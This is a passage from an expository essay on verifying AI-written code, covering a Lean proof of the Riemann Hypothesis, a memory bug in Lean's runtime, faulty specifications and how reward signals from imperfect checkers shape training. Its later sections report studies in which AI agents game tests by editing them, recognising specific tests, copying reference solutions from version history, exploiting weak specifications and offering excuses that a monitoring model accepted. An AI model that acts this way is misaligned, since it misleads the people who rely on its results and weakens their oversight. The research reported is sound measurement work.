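These tools had a prominent test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

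A week earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* gives the answers for this proof.

1. *Is the statement the right one?* Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which he hadn't written.
2. *Does the library compile?* Dozens of people compiled it, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched the original byte for byte. With so many machines involved, a chance hardware error is an unlikely explanation for the result.
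3. *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Comparator confirmed that it does. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) mentions a second, independent comparison tool, and both tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements.
4. *Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?* The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and every kernel accepted it. Nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 threads.

Some of these checks took longer than the certification. On 22 November, lean4lean had accepted all 175,187 modules, but the official kernel was still rechecking the complete exported proof. The export matters because, unlike the Lean source, it can't run code that interferes with a checker.

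Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The Collatz file shows that this can happen with two kernels. Here, con-leche and con-ron would also have to fail, and their proofs rule out ordinary programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. All the kernels implement Lean's logic, so a flaw in that logic could affect every one of them, but con-leche's consistency proof shows that the logic is consistent if set theory is. Together, these checks make a mistaken acceptance extremely unlikely.

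### Below the proof

A program needs more than a true theorem, because it also has to run. Lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, shows how much can depend on the layers below. One of its main theorems covers every byte array $d$ of less than a gigabyte and every compression level $\ell$:

$$|d| < 2^{30}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

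In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't give up early on learning it was verified. He also removed the optional links to the original C library. The agent then used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures, along with tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour.

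It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and code that reads several archive formats. It also used 48 handwritten files modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib. The 105,823,818 runs produced four inputs that crashed the program, but no memory errors in the verified code.

They did expose a memory error in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $n + 24$ bytes, the extra 24 being for its own records. A 64-bit number can't exceed $2^{64} - 1$, so larger sums wrap around to zero and continue from there. If a program asked for the largest possible size, the runtime therefore computed

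$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

It reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read up to $2^{64} - 1$ bytes into them. The excess would overwrite neighbouring memory, a fault that attackers often exploit. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug if its contents were listed as that size. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 to date, and therefore other Lean programs that let a user choose how many bytes to read. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

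The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's headers and had no theorems proved about it. The parser requested as much memory as the header said the data needed, without comparing that size with the size of the file. A stated size of several exabytes, too small to wrap around but far more than any computer's memory, made the program stop. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. The same check in lean-zip would have blocked the malicious ZIP file in both cases, although the runtime bug would have remained for other programs.

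Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker's file may have been made another way. The absence of memory errors in the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it first appears, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in code with no proofs. The testing mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so it might not have caught a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes. The evidence that lean-zip returns the right ones therefore comes mainly from the proof.

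An earlier study of larger systems, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), also found bugs outside the proofs. The researchers reviewed and tested IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems for computers that work together over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs came from false assumptions about the unproved parts, mostly where verified code met unverified code. A testing toolkit aimed at these points could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

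*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a similar boundary in its own software. The prover checks that the verified code uses its random-number source and network connections according to their contracts, but it doesn't check that the source and connections behave as those contracts specify. Extra proof checkers can't detect such failures because they would only confirm the same theorem about the verified code. Tests of the complete program can detect them because they run the compiler's output on a real operating system and processor.

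## Whether the specification says what was wanted

Even if every layer of the trusted base works, a proof can certify a useless program. Here is one in Verus:

```
fn largest(a: &Vec<i64>) -> (r: i64)
    requires a.len() >= 1
    ensures forall|j: int| 0 <= j < a.len() ==> a[j] <= r
{
    i64::MAX
}
```

The specification requires a result at least as large as every element of the array. The function doesn't read the array and returns the largest 64-bit integer, which no element can exceed. The proof is short and valid, so other proof checkers would accept it too.

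Adding the condition that the result occurs in the array repairs the specification, which then allows exactly one result for each array. If $r$ and $s$ both satisfy the two conditions for the same array, then $s \le r$ because $s$ is an element, and $r \le s$ because $r$ is an element, so they are equal. A C specification also has to say that the array stays unchanged, because otherwise a function could overwrite the array with zeros and return 0, which would then be the largest element. Rust and Dafny forbid such changes unless the function declares them.

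### How a specification can be wrong

Let $I$ be the set of input-output pairs that the user would accept, and $F$ the set that the formal specification accepts. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification faithful if $F = I$. The specification is too weak if $F$ contains pairs outside $I$, because a wrong program can then pass, and too strong if $F$ lacks pairs in $I$, because a correct program can then fail.

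Preconditions need extra care because excluding valid inputs makes the specification weaker, even though it makes the precondition look stricter. The program may do anything on an excluded input.

| Fault | Example for the maximum function | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | The result is at least every element | Returning the largest machine integer passes |
| Precondition too narrow | The array is in ascending order | Returning the last element passes |
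| Postcondition too strong | The result is greater than the elements at all other positions | No function passes, because of arrays like [3, 3] |
| Precondition too wide | The array may be empty | No function passes, because an empty array has no element to return |
| Contradictory precondition | The array is non-empty, and every element has a larger one in the array | Every function passes, because no array qualifies |
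| Model differs from the code | The model reads the whole array, but the real code stops one element early | The theorem is true of a different program |

Researchers describe weak and strong specifications as unsound and incomplete, but they disagree about which is which, so the plain words are safer.

One badly chosen type can make a precondition contradictory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. A language model had to translate the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The correct value is 45, since $3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x$.) The model declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. The translated claim therefore covered no cases, which made it provable.

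People make similar mistakes when they write specifications. Sosso and colleagues audited the CLEVER benchmark and sorted the 80 faulty reference specifications by cause. In 48 of them, the author had written the condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was using "and" instead of "if … then". For the maximum function, "the array is non-empty and the result occurs in it" is false for an empty array, so no program could satisfy it on every input. "If the array is non-empty, then the result occurs in it" allows any result for an empty array. Missing brackets changed the meaning of another 12. In 21 problems, the specification described the wrong task, such as decrypting a message instead of encrypting it.

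A proof can succeed despite such faults. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 104 of CLEVER's 161 problems, and 34 of those proofs relied on a faulty specification or a faulty supporting definition. Some of the 34 programs may do what the user wanted, but their proofs don't establish it. The agent succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems whose fault appeared to weaken the specification, and on only 21 of the other 64 faulty ones. People often notice that a specification is too strong when proofs fail, but one that is too weak makes the proof easier, so they have no reason to recheck it.

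### A proved model and a different program

Engineers often write a simplified model of a system and prove theorems about the model. The result applies to the real program only if the model describes it accurately. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to model the part of the etcd database that keeps several computers in agreement, it essentially reproduced a published description of the general method. Its model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. When leading language models wrote such system models, the results scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

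An implementation can also depart from a model that was accurate when engineers wrote the proof. This happened to Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they accept each transaction based on an account balance that is a few blocks out of date. The design sets aside a reserve in each account so that senders can still pay their fees. In July 2025, engineers proved in Rocq that senders can pay the fee for every accepted transaction when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks and exposed an error in the design before anyone had implemented it. The draft checked only the sender's balance, although a transaction can also drain someone else's account.

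The proof covered a model of the checks, and a separate C++ program carried them out. That program runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then confirms that the balances each transaction relied on were good enough. Some developers had just changed how code must record this reliance, but hadn't explained the change well to the rest of the team. The new reserve check didn't record it properly, so under certain timings a transaction could run without enough money for its fee. This crashed one computer on Monad's test network. Category Labs fixed the bug long before the main network opened.

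The theorem about the model was true throughout. The engineers later proved the C++ function equivalent to the model, and say this proof would have caught the bug. The Rust code that decides which transactions to accept has no such proof yet, and the model still assumes seven properties of the system around it.

### Trying a specification on examples

A specification can itself be tested. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) supplies correct and incorrect cases for each task in its benchmark. For a function that returns the maximum of an array, a good specification should accept 7 as the result for [3, 7, 5], reject 3 and 9, and reject an empty array as input. Testing 9 exposes a specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, which a program could satisfy by always returning the largest machine integer.

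The median Verina task has 5 correct cases and 12 incorrect ones. Lean can often decide directly whether a specification classifies a case correctly. If a condition about "all" or "some" values remains, the evaluator tests it on many generated values and returns "unknown" if the result is still undecided. One misclassified case proves that the specification is faulty, but as with any test suite, passing every case doesn't show that the specification is right on untested ones.

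A specification can also reject a wrong output for a bad reason. If its precondition excludes every array, it rejects 9 as the maximum of [3, 7, 5], but it also rejects the correct answer, 7. *VerusEval* (2026) therefore counts a rejection only if the specification accepts the input as valid.

The incorrect cases matter a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues had language models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors can try to break one another's solutions by submitting difficult inputs, called hacks. A successful hack makes a program produce a realistic wrong answer, which the specification should reject. The specification should also reject any hack that the site rejected as an invalid input. The average problem had 158 cases that a specification should accept and 76 that it should reject.

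With only the correct cases, GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to solve 77% of the problems. Adding the incorrect cases reduced this to 58%, so about a quarter of the specifications that had looked right also accepted at least one incorrect case. That share was 13% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When no real wrong answers are available, a tester can make some by altering correct outputs, much as mutation testing alters programs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, measures a specification's strength by the share of altered outputs it rejects. He describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and the result to have no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays, because it does not require every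 common element to occur in the result. The automatic check revealed this fault and other labelling errors that the reviewers had missed.

Checking deliberately faulty programs against a specification has the same purpose. The table shows which versions of the maximum function's specification reject each of three such programs, given suitable arrays.

| Faulty program | "At least every element" | "Occurs in the array" | Both conditions |
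|---|---|---|---|
| Return the largest machine integer | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Start the running maximum from 0 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Return the first element | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Each condition on its own accepts at least one faulty program. But the check covers only the faults that the tester thinks of, and real bugs are harder to anticipate. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the hundreds of real bugs collected from large Java projects, including some missed by an established tool that infers conditions from a program's runs.

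The order of work also matters, because a specification written after the program can inherit its bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines the specifications that three models wrote when shown faulty C code. For every model, over half of the false acceptances occurred because the specification described what the code did instead of what the requirement said. For GPT-5.5, the share was 82%. Less often, the specification was simply too weak. To avoid this problem, Verina's end-to-end task has a model write the specification without seeing its program.

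### Comparing a specification with another version

Another way to find mistakes is to write the same requirement down more than once. Stanford AI Lab's *Clover* takes a program, its formal annotations (the precondition and postcondition) and its English description, and checks whether all three agree. One of its six checks is an ordinary proof in Dafny that the program satisfies the annotations. In each of the others, a language model sees one of the three items, writes a new version of another from it, and Clover compares the new version with the original:

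- From the annotations, the model writes a program and a description.
- From the description, it writes annotations and a program.
- From the program, it writes a description.

A maximum function might be annotated only with the condition that its result is at least as large as every element. Dafny can prove that the code meets this weak annotation. But from the description "return the largest element", the model would probably write an annotation that also requires the result to be one of the elements. Dafny could not prove the two annotations equivalent, so Clover would reject the set of code, annotation and description.

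Clover's developers tested it with GPT-4 on 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and three incorrect ones. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct versions, or 52 when they repeated each check ten times, and it rejected all 180 incorrect ones. If the incorrect versions were a random sample of real mistakes, the $3/n$ rule would put the false acceptance rate below 1.7%. They were handmade, so the bound is only a rough guide. Clover's comparisons can also be wrong, since it compares programs by running unit tests and compares descriptions by asking GPT-4. More fundamentally, Clover checks only for agreement, so if the English description leaves out a requirement, a program and annotations that also leave it out will pass.

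CLEVER makes a stricter comparison by requiring a model to prove its specification equivalent to a human expert's. Lean checks the proof, so the result does not depend on unit tests or on grading by a language model. Sosso and colleagues identify three weaknesses in this method.

Checking a specification against an expert's version can give the wrong result because the expert's version may itself be wrong, as it was for about half of the problems. A correct specification then fails the check, and one that repeats the expert's mistake passes.

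The expert's version may also be one of several reasonable readings. In a task that asks for a root of a polynomial, every specification the models wrote required an exact root, but the reference allowed a small error that was not in the description. In other tasks, the versions differed over whether a filtered list must keep its original order. On the 80 problems with sound references, Claude produced a defensible specification for 78, according to the agents' own judgement and the researchers' inspection, but could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference. The method therefore rejected 13 of the 78 defensible specifications, or 17%.

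Finally, the form of the theorem allows empty successes. For specifications $P$ and $Q$, CLEVER requires a proof of

$$\forall f.\ \big(\forall x.\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

In words, every function $f$ either satisfies both specifications on all inputs or fails both. Suppose that $P$ describes the maximum of an array and $Q$ the minimum, and that both mistakenly allow empty arrays. No function can return an element of an empty array, so every function fails both specifications, and the theorem is true. Lean would then certify $P$ and $Q$ as equivalent, even though they describe different values. Claude proved two empty equivalences of this kind during the audit. Comparing the specifications input by input would prevent them, because $P$ and $Q$ disagree about [1, 2]. Requiring a program that satisfies each specification would also prevent them.

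These weaknesses make equivalence an unreliable way to score specifications, but failed equivalence proofs were very useful for finding faulty references. Claude's attempts to prove programs correct exposed only 44 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or supporting definition. It found nearly all of the other 37 when it had to explain why two specifications differed. An earlier audit, which tested the specifications on generated inputs, had flagged 18 of the 161 problems.

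### What people can judge

Every method so far relies on some other statement of what the user wanted, such as a set of examples or an expert's specification. Lahiri points out that the user is the only final authority. Even a simple request can be ambiguous in a way that a prover can't resolve. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives [1, 3, 4].

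Reading a formula is an error-prone way to check that it says what was wanted. Experts misjudged the specification for common elements, and people wrote CLEVER's faulty references. At least two researchers reviewed each Verina task, and every reference specification passed its tests, yet Sosso and colleagues later found six faulty tasks. Two had the wrong logic in the specification, two lacked a precondition, and two had bugs in the program. Language models are also unreliable reviewers. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

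People seem to do better with concrete cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. The user then judges whether a proposed output is right. If someone requests the elements that two lists share, they might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If they say no because the result should not contain repeats, TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of machine-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and finding inputs that separate the candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

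Asking for a counterexample can also make a reviewer more effective. Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty C++ code and the design document, and the model missed the bug that had crashed the test computer. When the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus proof. It found the bug when they asked for a counterexample to the same specification. This is one case, but the engineers report the same pattern elsewhere and now ask for counterexamples before attempting any proof. Failing to find a counterexample suggests that the program meets the specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification is right.

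### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions has become the difficult part of verification. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this expertise, but independent results support their view. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them (82%) when asked for an ordinary Python program, so for those tasks it could write the code but failed to state precisely what the code should do.

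The more hopeful view is that specifications are short, so reviewing them takes far less work than reviewing code. Category Labs agrees that people's main task is now to judge whether a theorem states the right property, but thinks ordinary engineers can learn to do this without becoming experts in proof. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen condition on a whole module can replace hundreds of conditions on its individual functions. The Riemann proof is an extreme example, since readers could check a short, established statement and leave the kernels to check the other 17 million lines.

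For ordinary programs the saving is smaller. In Verina, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program 38. Length is also a poor measure of the effort of reviewing a specification. Many of CLEVER's faults were a single wrong connective or a missing pair of brackets, and to notice them a reviewer has to think through what the formula means for empty lists, zeros and repeated values. The two positions are therefore compatible. A good specification greatly reduces how much people have to read, but they need to read the remaining lines more closely than most code, because no proof will reveal a mistake in them.

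The case for short specifications is strongest when the requirement already exists in a precise form. 3DGen, a system that Lahiri describes, translates published standards for network messages into a specialised specification language. A verified compiler then generates the code that reads the messages, and the system has done this for 20 formats. But most software has no such standard. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events as they arrive, and changes to existing software add the problem of stating what should stay the same.

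The central theorem for Category Labs' Monad guaranteed that users could pay their fees, but did not cover whether the system was convenient to use. "User-friendliness is hard to formally define", the engineers write, though they were able to define parts of it. An internal review found that the system cancelled some transactions unnecessarily. A short property would have ruled this out: the system cancels a transaction only if allowing it could leave some later, accepted transaction unable to pay its fee. The property is precise and easy to read, but the engineers thought of it only after the review had found the problem.

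It is even harder to specify what is wanted from a user interface. Suppose a hospital monitor displays the largest of a patient's recent readings. A short specification could require that the number on the screen equals the maximum, that it updates within a second, and that no other window covers it. A reviewer could check those three conditions in minutes, but they do not guarantee that a tired nurse will notice a dangerous reading, which depends on the nurse as well as the program. A designer could specify the exact size, colour and position of everything on the screen, and a verifier could check the result. But that specification might be as long as the interface code, and someone would still have to watch nurses use the monitor to learn whether the design works.

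## What search and training do to an imperfect oracle

A gap in a test suite or specification does no harm until a generator writes an incorrect program that passes because of it. How often that happens depends on the generator and the difficulty of the task, so an oracle that is reliable in one setting can be misleading in another. A search that keeps trying programs until one passes will sometimes accept an incorrect one by chance. Training that rewards every pass then makes the model more likely to write such programs again.

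### A pass on a hard task

Take an oracle that accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. When half of the candidates are correct, 98% of the accepted programs are correct. If the task is hard and only 1% of the candidates are correct, the same formula gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34$$

Out of 10,000 candidates, all 100 correct ones pass, but so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted programs are correct, although the oracle hasn't changed. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of correctness when the generator is weaker. To bring the share of accepted programs that are correct back to 98%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.02%.

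Retrying until a program passes will almost always produce one, but it doesn't make that program more likely to be correct, which it still is only a third of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false acceptances limit the accuracy of this method, however much computing power it uses. With a penalty for accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A likely reason is that easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go mostly to tasks the model can't solve, where a pass is more likely to be false.

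A weaker generator's accepted programs can be as reliable as a stronger one's, because its mistakes may be easier to catch. In the EvalPlus experiment, the original tests accepted 51% of GPT-4's wrong programs and only 7% of StarCoder's. But StarCoder also wrote far fewer correct programs, so about 14% of the accepted programs were wrong for both models. Stroebl and colleagues, however, found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its rate of false acceptances. They conclude that no amount of retrying lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

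### Patches that deleted functionality

Search algorithms exploited faulty checks long before language models wrote code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to land a simulated aircraft. The algorithm found a force so large that its value overflowed to zero in the simulator, which earned it a perfect score.

Automated program repair had the same problem on a larger scale. A system such as GenProg takes a program that fails a test, deletes, copies and swaps statements, and accepts a version that passes the whole suite. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the patches failed the tests, which the original experiments had missed because they ran the tests incorrectly. The overwhelming majority were wrong and had the same effect as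 deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems.

For example, suppose the loop in the maximum function runs one step too far and crashes, and the suite contains only [3, 1, 2] → 3 and [5] → 5. The correct repair changes the loop's limit, but deleting the loop also passes both tests, because the function then returns the first element. Deletions are easy to find and correct repairs are rare, so $p$ is very low in this search.

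Also in 2015, Edward Smith and colleagues tested patched programs on a second test suite that the repair tools hadn't used. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of these independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break some of the independent tests as to fix some. Researchers call this overfitting. It can happen without any intention to deceive, and novice programmers in the study overfitted too.

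### Adding a test for every wrong candidate

Counterexample-guided synthesis avoids overfitting to a fixed test suite by adding tests as the search proceeds. Armando Solar-Lezama developed it for Sketch, a system that completes programs in which the programmer has left holes. The synthesiser fills the holes in any way that gives the right result on every stored test. If it can't, the sketch has no solution. Otherwise, the verifier looks for an input on which the completed program violates the specification. Any such input becomes a new test, and the two steps repeat until the verifier establishes that none remains.

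Suppose the sketch for the maximum function has two holes. The running value can start from 0 or from the first element, and each pass can keep the smaller or the larger value, so there are four possible programs.

| Round | Stored tests | Program chosen | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Start from 0, keep the smaller | [3], because it returns 0 |
| 2 | [3] | Start from the first element, keep the smaller | [1, 2], because it returns 1 |
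| 3 | [3], [1, 2] | Start from 0, keep the larger | [−1], because it returns 0 |
| 4 | [3], [1, 2], [−1] | Start from the first element, keep the larger | None |

The system has to keep the old tests. The program from round 1 happens to give the right answer for [−1], so if the system kept only the newest test, the synthesiser could choose that program again. Each counterexample rules out at least the program that failed it, so the loop needs at most as many rounds as there are programs, and usually far fewer.

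The program from round 3 would have passed a fixed test suite of [3] and [1, 2]. The loop continued because the verifier searched for an error in that particular program. A verifier that searched only arrays of up to three elements would accept a program that reads only the first three elements. None of the four programs in this sketch does that, but a language model could write one that does. The more kinds of program a generator can produce, the more of them will fail only on inputs the verifier doesn't check.

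### Training on test results

Reinforcement learning turns each verdict into a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several programs for the same task and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes programs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model writes eight functions to find the maximum of an array. One is correct, one starts its running maximum at 0 and passes because the tests contain no all-negative array, and six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is about −0.6 for each failing function and about 1.7 for each passing one. Training therefore reinforces the incorrect function that passes as strongly as the correct one.

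A group in which every program gets the same reward provides no training signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the probability that a group is useful as $1 - q^K - (1-q)^K$, where each of its $K$ programs passes independently with probability $q$. On the hard task above, $q$ is 0.01 with a perfect oracle, and about 8% of eight-program groups are useful. A 2% false acceptance rate raises $q$ to about 0.03 and the share of useful groups to 21%. More groups then provide a training signal, but two thirds of the rewarded programs are wrong.

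Continued training can then raise the false acceptance rate, even though the tests stay the same. Suppose it makes every passing program 30 times as common. Correct programs rise from 1% of the model's output to 30%, and wrong programs that pass rise from about 2% to 59%. Although 70% of the programs are still wrong, the pass rate rises from 3% to 89%, which could be mistaken for near-mastery of the task. Of the wrong programs, 85% now pass, compared with 2% before training.

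In this example, a third of the accepted programs remain correct because training favours correct programs and exploits equally. That assumption may be optimistic, because one exploit can work on many tasks, whereas the model has to work out each correct solution separately. Exploits could therefore increase faster than correct solutions.

### Tasks with no honest pass

A pass obtained by a trick looks like any other pass, so exploits are hard to count. Zhong and colleagues therefore built tasks on which every pass is an exploit. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests to contradict the task description. The "one-off" version changes the expected output of a single test, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, they discarded tasks whose original fix failed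 in their setup and any altered version that the original fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions with feedback after each failure. They were told not to change the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description, so the right score was zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Stronger models generally exploited the tests more often, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Pass rates were much lower on the self-contained contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

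The models also exploited the tests in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the exploits by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised particular tests, interfered with how results were compared or gave different answers to repeated calls.

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the rates. The table gives results on the conflicting tasks.

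| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
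| One submission instead of several, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Where it worked, the tests were no stronger than before, which suggests that some exploits happen because the agent has no other acceptable way to finish. Stricter instructions helped far more on the contest problems than on large projects, so a prompt that works in a small trial may not work on a large project.

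A second language model that read the transcripts had the same weakness. It caught 86–89% of the exploits on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case it accepted an agent's claim that the faulty behaviour was needed for compatibility with older code. It isn't clear whether the agent invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

These rates don't measure how often an ordinary pass is an exploit, because most tasks have an honest solution. But contradictory tests also occur outside these experiments. OpenAI's audits found many benchmark tasks whose tests required something the description didn't ask for, and a model given such a task has much the same choice between following the description and passing the tests.

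### Exploits among ordinary passes

The more recent *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks whose tasks were meant to be solvable. Language models judged each run and counted it as a violation only if there was evidence of a specific exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and relevance to the grade. Two researchers checked 39 runs and agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31.

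The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing run was a violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In many of the violations, the agent used the project's version history, which still contained the reference solution. The tests worked as intended, but they couldn't show whether the agent had solved the problem or looked up the answer.

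The recent fall in the violation rate is partly due to counting only passed tasks. If a model stops exploiting a task and fails it instead, that task is no longer counted. Fable 5.1 passed 36 tasks in this comparison, and on those same 36 the older Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, so the drop to 11% is mostly real. Its cause is less clear, because Luo and colleagues didn't standardise the agents' access to the network or to version history. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on 96 tasks, which by the $3/n$ rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, the figures show that a stronger model doesn't always exploit its tests more than the one before it.

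Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the earlier rise. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling with additional reinforcement learning, took them substantially more often. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

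Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models exploiting the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. The two results are compatible. An impossible task has no honest solution, so its original difficulty mainly affects how hard it is to understand the code well enough to cheat. In Thaman's tasks, greater difficulty makes the honest solution harder to find while the shortcut remains.

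### Rewards from a program verifier

A program verifier accepts a program only if a proof covers every permitted input, so it seems to offer a better reward than tests. But a model trained on that reward can learn to exploit gaps in the specification. Tan trained a model with seven billion parameters on 618 Dafny tasks based on programming exercises. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if the program compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. It was also 0 if the program changed the precondition or postcondition, or used certain commands that switch off checking.

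The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks, the only ones the system had recorded. One task was a packing problem whose postcondition required only that the result not be negative. The model returned 0 and received the full reward. The specification was too weak, and a check for tampering could not have detected this because the model had left the specification unchanged.

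In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as exploitation too. The resulting program is correct, so the reward was accurate, but it reinforced calling the helper rather than writing a solution. Five records are also too few to show how much of the overall gain came from either kind of shortcut.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks from a wider collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description and how much of the solution they gave away. Filtering left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. Training on these raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. These scores are lower than the earlier ones, but the difference doesn't measure how much exploitation had inflated the earlier scores, because the filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones.

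In a later run, a larger model had up to four attempts per task and saw Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it verified rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. The thesis's summary gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the average reward of the smaller model with one attempt. The larger model also learned little about repairing failed attempts; 87 of the 90 successful held-out runs that Tan logged succeeded on the first attempt.

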